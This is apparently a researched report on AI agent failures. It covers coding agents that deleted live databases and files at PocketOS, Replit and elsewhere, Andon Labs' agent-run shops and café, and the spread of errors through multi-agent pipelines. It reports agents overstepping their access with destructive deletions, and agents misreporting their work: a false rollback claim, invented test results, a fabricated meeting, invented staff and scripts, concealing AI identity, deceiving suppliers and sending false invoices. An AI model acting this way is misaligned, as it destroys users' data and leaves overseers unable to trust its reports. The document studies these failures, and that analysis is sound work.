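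The confession also overstates the agent's violations. One of the rules it quotes forbids destructive commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a cloud disk is not a Git command, so on a literal reading the agent did not break that rule. Whoever wrote the rule had probably not imagined that a coding agent would access the disks. The instruction never to guess did apply, but the agent had to judge for itself whether it was guessing.

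### Replit's agent and the code freeze

A similar deletion happened nine months earlier, in July 2025, on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had spent nine days building an app there when the agent deleted the app's live database. By SaaStr's count, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

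Lemkin had declared a freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr writes that Replit's design made it impossible to enforce one. When the agent's queries came back empty, it ran commands that wiped the data. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but the test and live versions of the app on Replit shared one database, which SaaStr's team had not realised.

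The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data anyway. SaaStr calls the agent's statement deception, but also mentions another possible explanation, that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. That could account for the false claim about the rollback, but not for the invented test results and fake data that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, lists in its entry on the case.

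Neither side disputes the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called it "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the company also planned to compensate Lemkin. Some observers were more critical of Lemkin, and The Stack's headline attributed the deletion to him. Masad's main remedy was to separate the development and production databases. Replit's current documentation describes a development database for the editor and a production database for the published app, so later experiments don't directly change live data. This separation protects customers even if the agent ignores instructions as readily as before.

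### Cases with one source or two stories

In October 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing unnamed sources, that an AI agent had deleted the whole season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality competition that TV4 had planned to air from 22 November. According to the report, the production company Mastiff had given the agent access to the server holding the finished edit. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarises the report and adds that TV4 confirmed only a "technical breakdown".

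TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an AI agent had acted independently and blamed human error. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, points out that her wording does not rule out an agent acting under someone's direction. Headlines went further than the evidence in both directions, from Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* to Priestley's (2026) *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous, and TV4 was speaking about another company's server.

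In both versions, the edit is gone, the raw footage survives, and editors must cut the season again. Lindqvist also said that the production company's backup had not worked. A working backup would have made the delay, which now lasts until 2027, much shorter, no matter who or what deleted the files.

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer's account is the only evidence of the loss, and the post had disappeared by the time TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported the story. If the account is accurate, it explains how the deletion happened better than most such reports do.

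According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to copy some files, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten tasks went well. The eleventh was to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 Windows folders that were pointers to folders in the live project. When the agent cleaned up, it did not recognise them as pointers and followed them. It deleted about 55,550 files, when only about 7,300 were meant to be deleted. It also deleted the contents and history that Git stored on the same computer, leaving an index that listed thousands of file names but could not restore the files.

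The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something. This warning was more useful than the false statement from Replit's agent, since anything the developer did next might have made recovery harder. Commenters on Reddit mostly blamed the developer for ignoring basic precautions. But *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* notes that the agent had written the faulty cleanup script itself. An instruction to leave the originals alone is also easy to understand.

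The dispute at Amazon is mostly about what counts as the cause of an AWS disruption in December 2025, which was separate from the DynamoDB outage that October. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a live system, and that the agent had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The newspaper said the resulting interruption lasted 13 hours.

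Amazon replied that the cause was user error in configuring access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same effect. It described the event as very limited, affecting only one region of the service that customers use to examine their cloud spending. It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second incident involving an AI tool had affected AWS. Amazon did not deny that Kiro was involved in the December event. Amazon sells Kiro and has an obvious interest in defending it, but its explanation is compatible with the newspaper's, because an agent with narrower permissions could not have deleted the environment.

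### What the cases have in common

Five conditions recur in these cases: the agent is attempting a plausible repair, it has more access than the task needs, test systems are not firmly separated from live ones, the agent can reach the backups, and no person has to confirm the deletion. Some cases fit this pattern more closely than others.

| Case | Attempted repair | Excess access | Test and live systems | Backups | Confirmation |
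|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Delete a disk to clear a login error | Token for the whole account | Separate, but one token opened both | Ordinary backups lost from view, offsite copies survived | None |
| Replit | React to empty query results | Agent could change live data | One shared database | Rollback worked | A freeze in words only |
| Television edit | Unknown | Alleged | Unknown | Did not work, for reasons TV4 has not explained | Unknown |
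| 48,000 files | Clean up a test copy | Agent could delete the live project | Joined by 614 pointers | Local Git history deleted | Not reported |
| AWS | Delete and recreate an environment | Engineer's permissions wider than expected | Not reported | Not reported | No second person's approval, according to the Financial Times |

PocketOS is the only case that clearly shows all five features, and even there one set of backups survived. The television edit can't count as support for the pattern until someone establishes that an agent was involved. Excess access is the most consistent feature. Least privilege, the rule that each agent gets only the access its current task needs, is meant to prevent it.

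Deleting and rebuilding is often a sensible repair in software development. Programmers commonly delete a broken test environment and create a new one because that is quicker than finding the fault. This is safe as long as what they delete is disposable. In the PocketOS and Claude Code cases, the agents started with something that was meant to be disposable but ended up destroying something that wasn't.

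The same could happen outside software. Suppose the mug firm's dispatch agent finds two conflicting entries for a customer and deletes one to resolve the conflict. If the deleted entry contained the unshipped order, the business loses the order, even though the agent was allowed to edit the customer list and the list now looks tidier. This loss would be less dramatic than a missing database and might go unnoticed for weeks.

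### Was the model or the system at fault?

The surrounding system was arguably at fault. Railway's interface carried out an authenticated request, as it would have for a scheduled script or an engineer. A token that can delete a company's database is a hazard when stored in an ordinary file, no matter who finds it. In the terms used by Avižienis and colleagues, the token was a vulnerability. Amazon's defence of Kiro follows the same reasoning.

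But a scheduled script doesn't search unrelated files for a token when it meets an obstacle. Abdelwahab, whose employer had the most to gain from blaming the agent, points out that a person who runs a command knows why, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift. He adds that agents tend to carry on after a mistake and make things worse. The agent in the 48,000-file case reportedly did the opposite, so this is probably true only of some agents and situations.

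A different setup would have prevented or reduced each of these losses, whatever the model did. PocketOS would have kept its live database if the agent's token had been limited to staging. Lemkin would have lost only test data if his test and live data had been in separate databases. A copy on another machine would have saved the developer's files. It is unclear whether a better model would have helped, because nobody has published reruns of these tasks with different models. Crane had already paid for what he considered the best model on sale and had given it explicit safety rules.

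This makes the surrounding system the better place to spend money first. The model also matters, because engineers protect only the routes they remember. Railway had put a delay on its website but not on its older interface, and the agent used the older interface. If a firm wants agents that can find another way when the first one fails, those agents will also try routes that its engineers have forgotten, and how often they do depends on the model.

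How data was deleted can also affect whether it can be restored. After the PocketOS recovery, a Railway customer asked for the same help on the company's forum, in a thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. Somebody had erased the data from inside a database whose disk still existed. The reply called these two very different scenarios because Railway's snapshot protects against the deletion of a disk. An agent that empties a database without deleting its disk could therefore do damage that is harder to reverse than the deletion at PocketOS.

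### How often this happens

No one has published a usable rate for how often agents with valid access destroy data or services. Calculating it requires the number of destructive incidents and the number of tasks in which an agent could have caused one, and only the agents' users and vendors can supply the second number.

Incident databases only partly help with the first number. The AI Incident Database has an entry each for Replit and PocketOS, but it builds entries from published reports, so it measures publicity as much as failure. Its PocketOS entry does mention that Railway helped recover the data. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary that lists all backups as deleted and the data loss as significant. A count of permanently lost databases based on that summary would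 wrongly include PocketOS.

Published reports can undercount or overcount agent failures. A firm has little reason to report an incident if it restores its data in ten minutes, and good reasons not to if it loses customers' records. But a failure blamed on an AI agent attracts more interest than a failed backup, and Landymore remarks that blaming AI has become fashionable. If TV4's account is right, the season's edit should not be counted as an agent failure, though it received more attention than most actual agent failures.

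Security vendors have also published figures, including 188 cases collected by Cyera, which sells data-security software, and a survey of British firms. One objection to both is that the publishers benefit from alarm, but a bigger problem is that neither comes with the number of tasks the agents performed. The 188 incidents would be a rate of about one in 5,300 if agents had performed a million tasks, but one in 5.3 million if they had performed a billion. The share of firms reporting an incident is also hard to interpret, because a firm that runs a million tasks a year has far more chances to have one than a firm that runs fifty.

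Reports of deletions have continued with newer models. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it to undo an error. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, an automatic switch to an older model may have contributed to the deletion. Many of the publicised cases involve Anthropic's models, but this could be because many programmers use them, not because they are more likely to delete things. Without usage figures, it is impossible to tell which explanation is right or whether the risk per task is rising or falling.

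A firm's own experience is also a poor guide to how often an agent fails, unless that experience is long. The developer who lost 48,000 files had watched ten tasks finish without trouble. Ten successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 26%. After 1,000 successes, the upper limit is still 0.3%, which for a firm running 200 tasks a day could mean a failure every other day. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are alike, and the eleventh task may have differed from the first ten only because it involved 614 items that looked like folders but weren't.

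## What happened when agents ran shops and a café

An agent can delete a database in seconds, but the damage from running a shop badly builds up over weeks. The agent can set prices a little too low and order a little too much, and nobody may notice until the money has gone. The fullest public record of these slower failures comes from Andon Labs, which has let agents run vending machines since early 2025 and a shop and a café since April 2026.

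### An office shop that lost money

The first shop, in Anthropic's San Francisco office, was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. For about a month in spring 2025, an agent nicknamed Claudius ran it, using the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over Slack. It was instructed to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

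The agent's email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent. The experiment therefore tested the agent's decisions but not how it would cope with suppliers who had their own interests.

The agent found unusual products quickly and refused requests for dangerous ones, but it lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent said it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a refrigerator where staff could get it for free. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. The steepest loss began with a joke request for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Other employees wanted metal cubes too, and the agent bought many and sold them at a loss because it quoted prices without looking up the cost.

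Customers also talked the agent into giving them discount codes and free items. When an employee questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who made up about 99% of the customers, the agent agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes. Within days it was offering them again, because nothing in the set-up made it keep to its decision. Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests.

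The oddest episode began on 31 March, when the agent described a conversation with someone at Andon Labs called "Sarah", who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. When employees objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded a meeting with security that never took place, where it had supposedly learned that the confusion was an April Fool's joke. It then returned to normal. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode, though it concedes that parts of the set-up had misled the agent. For a business, the imaginary meeting is probably the more worrying part, because anyone who relied on the agent's notes would have accepted the false explanation and stopped investigating.

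### What the manager agent changed

In the second phase, the agent ran on newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5) and had better tools. According to the follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), it gained a customer database, a web browser, and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. It could also create payment links, so customers paid before it ordered their items. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

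According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required the agent to research the price and delivery time before answering a customer's request for a new product. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates lengthened, but both became more realistic. Anthropic compares this to bureaucracy, where checklists provide institutional memory. A checklist also addresses the problem with the discount codes, because it works even when the agent can no longer see the reasons for it.

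It is uncertain how much the procedure contributed, because the experiment did not isolate one change from the others. Anthropic kept changing the models, tools and instructions, and its employees were growing tired of haggling.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets. Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. After Seymour Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total.

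The agent may now be giving away in refunds much of what it used to give away in discounts. A 25% discount on a $4 drink costs the shop $1, while a full refund costs $4. Anthropic concludes that the business may have begun to make money despite its manager.

The manager's figures also needed checking. One message to Claudius gave a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20 and a gap of $12,287.25, but the correct gap is $12,350.80. The error of about $64 did no harm here, but a subordinate agent that plans from such messages has no reason to check them. On some nights the two agents also exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours, until Anthropic curbed this with firmer instructions.

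Anthropic attributes the manager's poor results to both agents using the same underlying model and so sharing many weaknesses and blind spots, which is an example of the correlated-error problem.

Another new agent, Clothius, did better. It designed and ordered custom T-shirts, hats and other goods, many of which sold at a decent profit. Anthropic partly credits the clear division of work between Clothius and Claudius. Giving a second agent a separate job seems to have helped more than asking one to supervise the first, though one example of each is weak evidence.

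### Onions, an election and a newsroom

The shop's remaining weaknesses were mostly in judgement and in knowing whom to believe. In one case, an engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash suggested 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with one side paying the other any difference between that price and the January price. Neither agent saw a problem until another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law, bans such contracts. Cash then cancelled the plan.

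Few shopkeepers would know that law, so ignorance of it is forgivable. The commercial judgement was worse, because the shop had no use for onions and would have owed the engineer $140 if their price had reached a dollar a pound in January. A person running a snack refrigerator would probably have questioned whether to speculate on onion prices at all.

When an employee reported shoplifting, the agent offered them a job as security officer at $10 an hour. That was below California's minimum wage, and the agent had no authority to hire anyone.

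During a vote on the manager's name, one employee claimed that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. Claudius accepted the block of votes without evidence. After someone proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", the agent announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the project's organisers had to take back control. Counting one vote per Slack account would have exposed the false block vote, but it would not have stopped the agent from confusing naming a manager with choosing one.

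Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), which covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, describes a case with more money at stake. The software showed the agents only the display names of Slack users. Some people copied the profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a person still had to complete every purchase. A better model could have rejected the price, but it could not have distinguished the impostors from the employee, so that problem should be fixed in the scaffold.

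Anthropic then let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom. The agent had to order inventory, set prices and make a profit, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Slashdot says that the reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire inventory and that it went bankrupt. The giveaways included a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

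In the newsroom, the agent gave away goods it was supposed to sell and let customers make a decision that belonged to the owner. But the second phase had added no new defences against manipulation, so the test provides little evidence of how well such defences would have worked.

### Andon Market and the forgotten policy

Andon Labs moved to a larger business in April 2026. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district and gave Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a $100,000 budget, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna hired the staff, designed the brand, set the opening hours, commissioned a mural and stocked the shop with books, candles, prints and games.

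Luna got the shop ready for opening day but failed to schedule anyone to work, according to SFist (2026). Luna also placed large, unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Four months after the opening, the shop had made sales but no profit.

According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna also chose not to tell job applicants that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them. This was an omission rather than an invented fact like the payment account at the office shop, but it was apparently deliberate and would have mattered more to an applicant.

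The shop's best-known failure involved an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier, but Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), summarising a report in *Time*, says the handbook had "disappeared" from the agent's working memory. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training but took no action under the employee's contract. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

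Headlines about an AI firing a worker mostly missed how long the agent took to act. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Memory problems may not fully explain the delay, since the agent kept sending warnings and so had evidently noticed the worker's lateness. Reluctance to disappoint someone, which was why the vending machines had lost so much money, could explain it equally well.

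### The Stockholm café

The café opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of $21,000 and an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. Willison (2026), quoting Andon Labs, reports that in the first week of inventory Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. Its stranger purchases included 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves and nine litres of coconut milk, which the baristas put on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

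Landymore reports that Mona ordered too much bread on some days and too late on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. PC Gamer reports that Mona also often messaged them outside working hours.

Andon Labs' staff suspected that a limited context window was the cause. Forgetting earlier orders could explain repeat purchases, but not the eggs, because Mona was wrong about what the kitchen could do. It also can't explain the 3,000 gloves if they came in a single order.

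By mid-May the café had made about $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports. Some of the spending was on setup. But Tuutti writes that on many days in November, running the model cost as much as the café's revenue or more, so the café could not have made a profit on those days even if it had paid nothing for coffee beans, rent or baristas.

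### What people still did

None of these businesses ran without people, and the people did more than carry boxes.

| Business | Work people did | Decisions people made or reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Office shop and vending machines | Restocking, deliveries, placing orders, paying refunds | Final approval of purchases, review of at least some outgoing emails, rescue from bad deals |
| Andon Market | Serving customers and looking after the shop | Signing the lease, employing the staff, approving the dismissal |
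| Stockholm café | Making and serving food and drinks | Baristas objected to unusable goods, and police returned a faulty permit application |

Human reviewers stopped some of the agents' worst ideas. At one vending machine, a customer who claimed to have a million dollars asked for new language-processing algorithms, and the agent drafted an email to MIT about licensing them. Reviewers rejected the email before it was sent. At Andon Market, Andon Labs formally employs the workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, so that nobody's livelihood depends on the agent's judgement alone.

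People outside the business also had to check the agent's work, unpaid and without having agreed to it. Mona applied to the Swedish police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police returned the application for revision. When Mona made a mistake with an order, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY". Willison considers this unethical and argues that the operators should review any outgoing action that affects outsiders. This review would also help the business, since suppliers who receive enough false emergencies may stop responding to real ones.

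The agents' results would have been worse without all this help. For example, the $5 MacBook sales lost no money because somebody declined to buy the laptops.

### Which failures eased

The failures fall into five overlapping groups: memory, physical knowledge, excessive helpfulness, law and identity checks.

Better tools reduced memory failures but did not eliminate them. The second phase of Project Vend gave the agent reminders and a customer database, yet a year later Luna, running on a newer model, still lost track of its attendance policy. The policy was still in storage, so more storage would not have helped. Luna lacked a prompt to check it, such as a weekly task comparing arrival times with the rules.

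The agents' physical knowledge showed little sign of improving. The worst mistakes of this kind come from the later businesses, but this may be because running a café requires more physical knowledge than stocking a snack refrigerator. A list of the kitchen's equipment might have prevented the egg order. It would have helped less with the permit sketch, which required someone to look at the street outside.

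Excessive helpfulness caused the largest losses, at least on paper. One of Andon Labs' vending agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4, announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, and agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It sold another customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. When someone asked whether this was viable, the agent calculated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 for $40 in revenue. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders.

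The same eagerness to satisfy people led agents to make things up. An agent running on GPT-5 described a purchasing script it did not have, then supplied the script's name and inputs when Andon Labs' staff challenged it. Another agent, using a small open model, invented a pricing team with four named members and a safety inspection report that found no fire hazards. Andon Labs says that most of its agents' false statements look unintentional, and that practically all those that look like deception involve inventing something to please a customer.

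Stricter instructions and procedures reduced the unwise discounts at Anthropic's shop. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal also helped, but someone has to notice when the agent needs a reminder.

Pushing agents harder towards profit can lead them to deceive or spam people. In September 2026, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) described a 72-hour trial in which seven models each received $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing. One agent, on the model Qwen 3.8, sent strangers more than $12,000 in invoices for work it had not done, which the operators voided immediately. Another, on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Recent models do make money in Andon Labs' simulated vending business, where three of them turned $500 into averages of between $9,235 and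 $14,428 in a simulated year. But all three deceived their suppliers, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The models and instructions differed between trials, so these results do not show that agents are becoming more ruthless. However, an agent that no longer gives stock away may still be unsafe to trust with a business's accounts.

There is little evidence on how well agents follow the law. Nobody has repeated the onion or minimum-wage cases with newer models, and Andon Labs avoids some of the hardest questions by acting as the legal employer.

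Software can partly solve the problem of checking identity by showing an agent a user's unique account instead of a display name. This would expose a copied profile, but not a false claim by a real colleague, as in the vote on the manager's name.

Newer models have not yet made such businesses profitable. In Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench, three current models started 15 businesses with $1,000 each and no human help. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. An agent can rank well over 77 hours by spending almost nothing, so the ranking is a poor guide to which model would run a business best.

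### Limits of the evidence

Andon Labs ran nearly all of these businesses, and the incidents it published are a selection from months of activity. They show which failures can happen but not how often, because they come without a count of the ordinary decisions that went right.

The customers were unusual too. Employees of AI companies tried to trick the vending agents, usually several times a day at each site. Andon Labs treats this as free safety testing and accepts that it makes the trials somewhat less realistic. A shop with ordinary customers would probably get fewer absurd requests, though one with valuable stock might attract more determined fraud.

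Publicity distorts the sales figures. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except as marketing for Andon Labs, and admits that reporting on it gives the company what it wants. The founders did not expect the shop to make much money. The café took roughly $200 a day in its first month. By November it logged fewer than ten purchases on most days, which could hardly add up to $200 at café prices, so many early customers were probably curious visitors. Luna likewise writes of its own shop that novelty brings people in only once.

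There is also a conflict of interest. Andon Labs' main business is testing models for AI companies before release, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, and it has vending machines in the offices of OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Anthropic made the model, hosted the shop and published the results. It is hard to say which way this biases the findings. Vivid failures make testing look more necessary, but the companies that pay for the tests would rather see their models succeed. Bottleneck Labs, a separate operator, also recorded no revenue, which is some reassurance, although its trial lasted only three days.

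Nobody ran a comparison shop with a human manager. Many new shops and cafés lose money in their first year, and a person given the same lease, the same $100,000 and the same choice of candles and books might have lost money too. However, a human manager would probably have scheduled staff for opening day, which the agent did not do.

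## How one agent's error spreads to others

Most of the mistakes in Andon Labs' shops and café ended when they reached a person, such as the barista who objected to the eggs. If a mistake reaches another agent instead, that agent may build on it. This can start a cascading failure, in which a failure in one part causes failures in others, which cause more in turn.

### From planner to worker to checker

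Many agent systems split a job between a planner that writes instructions, a worker that carries them out, and a checker that approves or rejects the result. Suppose the mug firm works this way, and a customer emails to order 40 mugs, half with the company's old logo and half with the new one. The planner writes "40 mugs with the new logo". The worker prepares a print file that follows this instruction. The checker compares the file with the instruction, finds that they match, and approves it.

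Only the planner misread the email. The worker never saw it, and the instruction it received was clear and possible to carry out. Reid and colleagues note that developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction, so even an agent that could spot a problem may go along with it. Free text also makes errors harder to spot, because a guess written in a fluent sentence looks the same as a fact.

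The checker also did its job by comparing the file with the plan. Reid and colleagues call this a *task verification gap*, meaning that each agent's work gets checked but no agent compares the final output with what the user asked for.

Long jobs give such errors many chances to start. If a job has fifty independent steps that are each 99% reliable, and failed steps can't be retried, all fifty succeed about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Retries improve the odds if a check catches the failure. If the check catches nine in ten failed steps and the agent gets one more try at each, the whole job succeeds about 95% of the time. If it catches only half, the job succeeds about 78% of the time.

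Retries would not have helped with the logos because no step reported a failure, and a second attempt from the same instruction would have produced the same file. The calculation also leaves out that some errors don't affect the result, while an early error can make every later step more likely to go wrong.

### What the failure counts show

Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, produced the taxonomy of failures that many later studies use. Experts first worked through 150 traces, which are full records of what the agents in a system wrote and did. The complete collection has 1,642 traces from seven software frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), with a language model doing the labelling. It contains 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

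- System design issues, where agents depart from their task or role, or don't know when to stop.
- Inter-agent misalignment, where agents ignore each other's input, withhold information, drift off the task or guess when they should ask.
- Task verification failures, where checks are missing, incomplete or wrong.

One job can go wrong in more than one of these ways. The mug firm's planner departed from its task, and the check that followed was incomplete.

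The failure rates from this work are now mostly of historical interest. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts the shares of the three groups at 42%, 37% and 21%, apparently from an early revision. *Maat* (2026), which proposes fixed rules for checking handoffs, omits the rates for individual failures because they changed between revisions. The traces also come from models that are now old.

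*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to investigation tasks run on three newer models. Incorrect verification was the error that best distinguished failed runs from successful ones. It appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Part of this gap is inevitable, because a wrong final answer must have got past any checks in the run. But with two of the three models, verification also went wrong in about half of the successful runs, so a good result is weak evidence that the checking works.

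The possible failures also depend on how the agents are connected. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that each hold private information, as agents from different companies would. Some failures on the older list, such as losing a shared conversation history, cannot happen in these teams. The teams can also fail in ways that are not on that list, such as never discovering that one agent has a useful ability.

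Cemri and colleagues argued that better models alone would not remove these failures, because an organisation of capable individuals can still fail if it is badly structured (quoted by Patel and colleagues). Tests with 2026 models, described below, are consistent with this.

### How much depends on the first plan

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) measured how a mistake in the first step affects later steps. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Claude Sonnet filled the roles of planner, executor and critic in eight combinations. They answered 673 multiple-choice questions on Python code, logic and standardised exams. The planner proposed an answer, the executor saw that answer and then answered the question itself, and the critic reviewed the executor's answer.

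The planner's first answer was wrong in under 1% of cases with Gemini on the Python questions, but in 40% with GPT-4o on the exam questions. Barrak concludes that the planner's error rate is the strongest predictor of whether the whole chain fails.

The accuracy figures imply that the later agents repaired somewhat more errors than their reported correction rates suggest. Executors corrected between 1.3% and 10.0%, and critics between 2.7% and 5.2%, which Reid and colleagues read as a small fraction of the earlier errors. However, these rates appear to be shares of all questions, including the many that needed no repair. In the two combinations with GPT-4o as planner, 213 of 526 first answers to exam questions were wrong, but only about 84 final answers were. About 60 of those 84 came from the combination in which GPT-4o also played the other two roles, and about 24 from the one in which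 Claude and Gemini followed it.

Across the whole experiment, about 900 first answers and 690 final answers were wrong. The later agents corrected some wrong answers and spoiled some right ones, for a net reduction in errors of a little under a quarter. Most wrong plans went uncorrected, even though every agent could see the original question and solve it from scratch. The mug firm's worker had only the plan, so it would probably have corrected even fewer errors.

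### A model of how a false claim spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model the spread of a single false claim much as epidemiologists model an infection. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the claim in round t. In the next round, it is

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

The product runs over every agent j whose output agent i reads. β is the chance that a misled agent passes the claim on to a given reader in one round, and δ is the chance that a misled agent stops relying on it. The first term covers an agent that already relied on the claim, and the second covers one that adopts it.

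In this model, an agent is more likely to adopt a claim when more of its colleagues repeat it, even if they add no evidence. For systems where all the agents talk to each other, the best-fitting β was 0.37. An agent that reads one misled colleague therefore has a 37% chance of adopting the claim in a round, and an agent that reads three has a 75% chance.

While few agents hold the claim, their number tends to grow if βρ(A) > δ. A is a table of which agents read which others, and its spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how strongly those links reinforce each other. The fitted values of δ ranged from 0 to 0.025, so agents almost never recovered without help.

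In a strictly one-way chain, ρ(A) is zero, so the inequality predicts no growth, but a claim can still travel from the first agent to the last. Xie and colleagues treat their risk indicator as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated prediction.

Researchers tested how errors spread in six common frameworks by planting a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's standing instructions. In five of the six, all the agents came to rely on the notice, including in set-ups with a reviewer or quality-assurance role. Where agents broadcast to each other, this happened within three steps. Delay also made correction harder. Agents had done one round of contaminated work before an intervention at step 2, and 3.9 rounds before one at step 6.

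How far an error spread depended heavily on the position of the first misled agent. In two frameworks with a central manager, an error planted in the manager reached every agent, while an error planted in a worker led to infection rates of only 9.7% and 15.9%.

The spread was near-total partly because the notice was in the agents' standing instructions, which models are trained to follow. When Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it reached the finished work in fewer than 12% of runs in nearly every setting. When the same kind of claim was presented as company policy or a security notice, it reached the finished work in 77% to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks. An honest mistake can gain the same authority, for instance when a planner writes down a guess as a requirement.

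An error can also spread through a shared file, without any message. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one, running on OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look up the list, and the Claude agent created an empty file with a suitable name. The agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, each spending more than eight hours on it, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Using more than one model did not stop the error.

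### How the arrangement of agents matters

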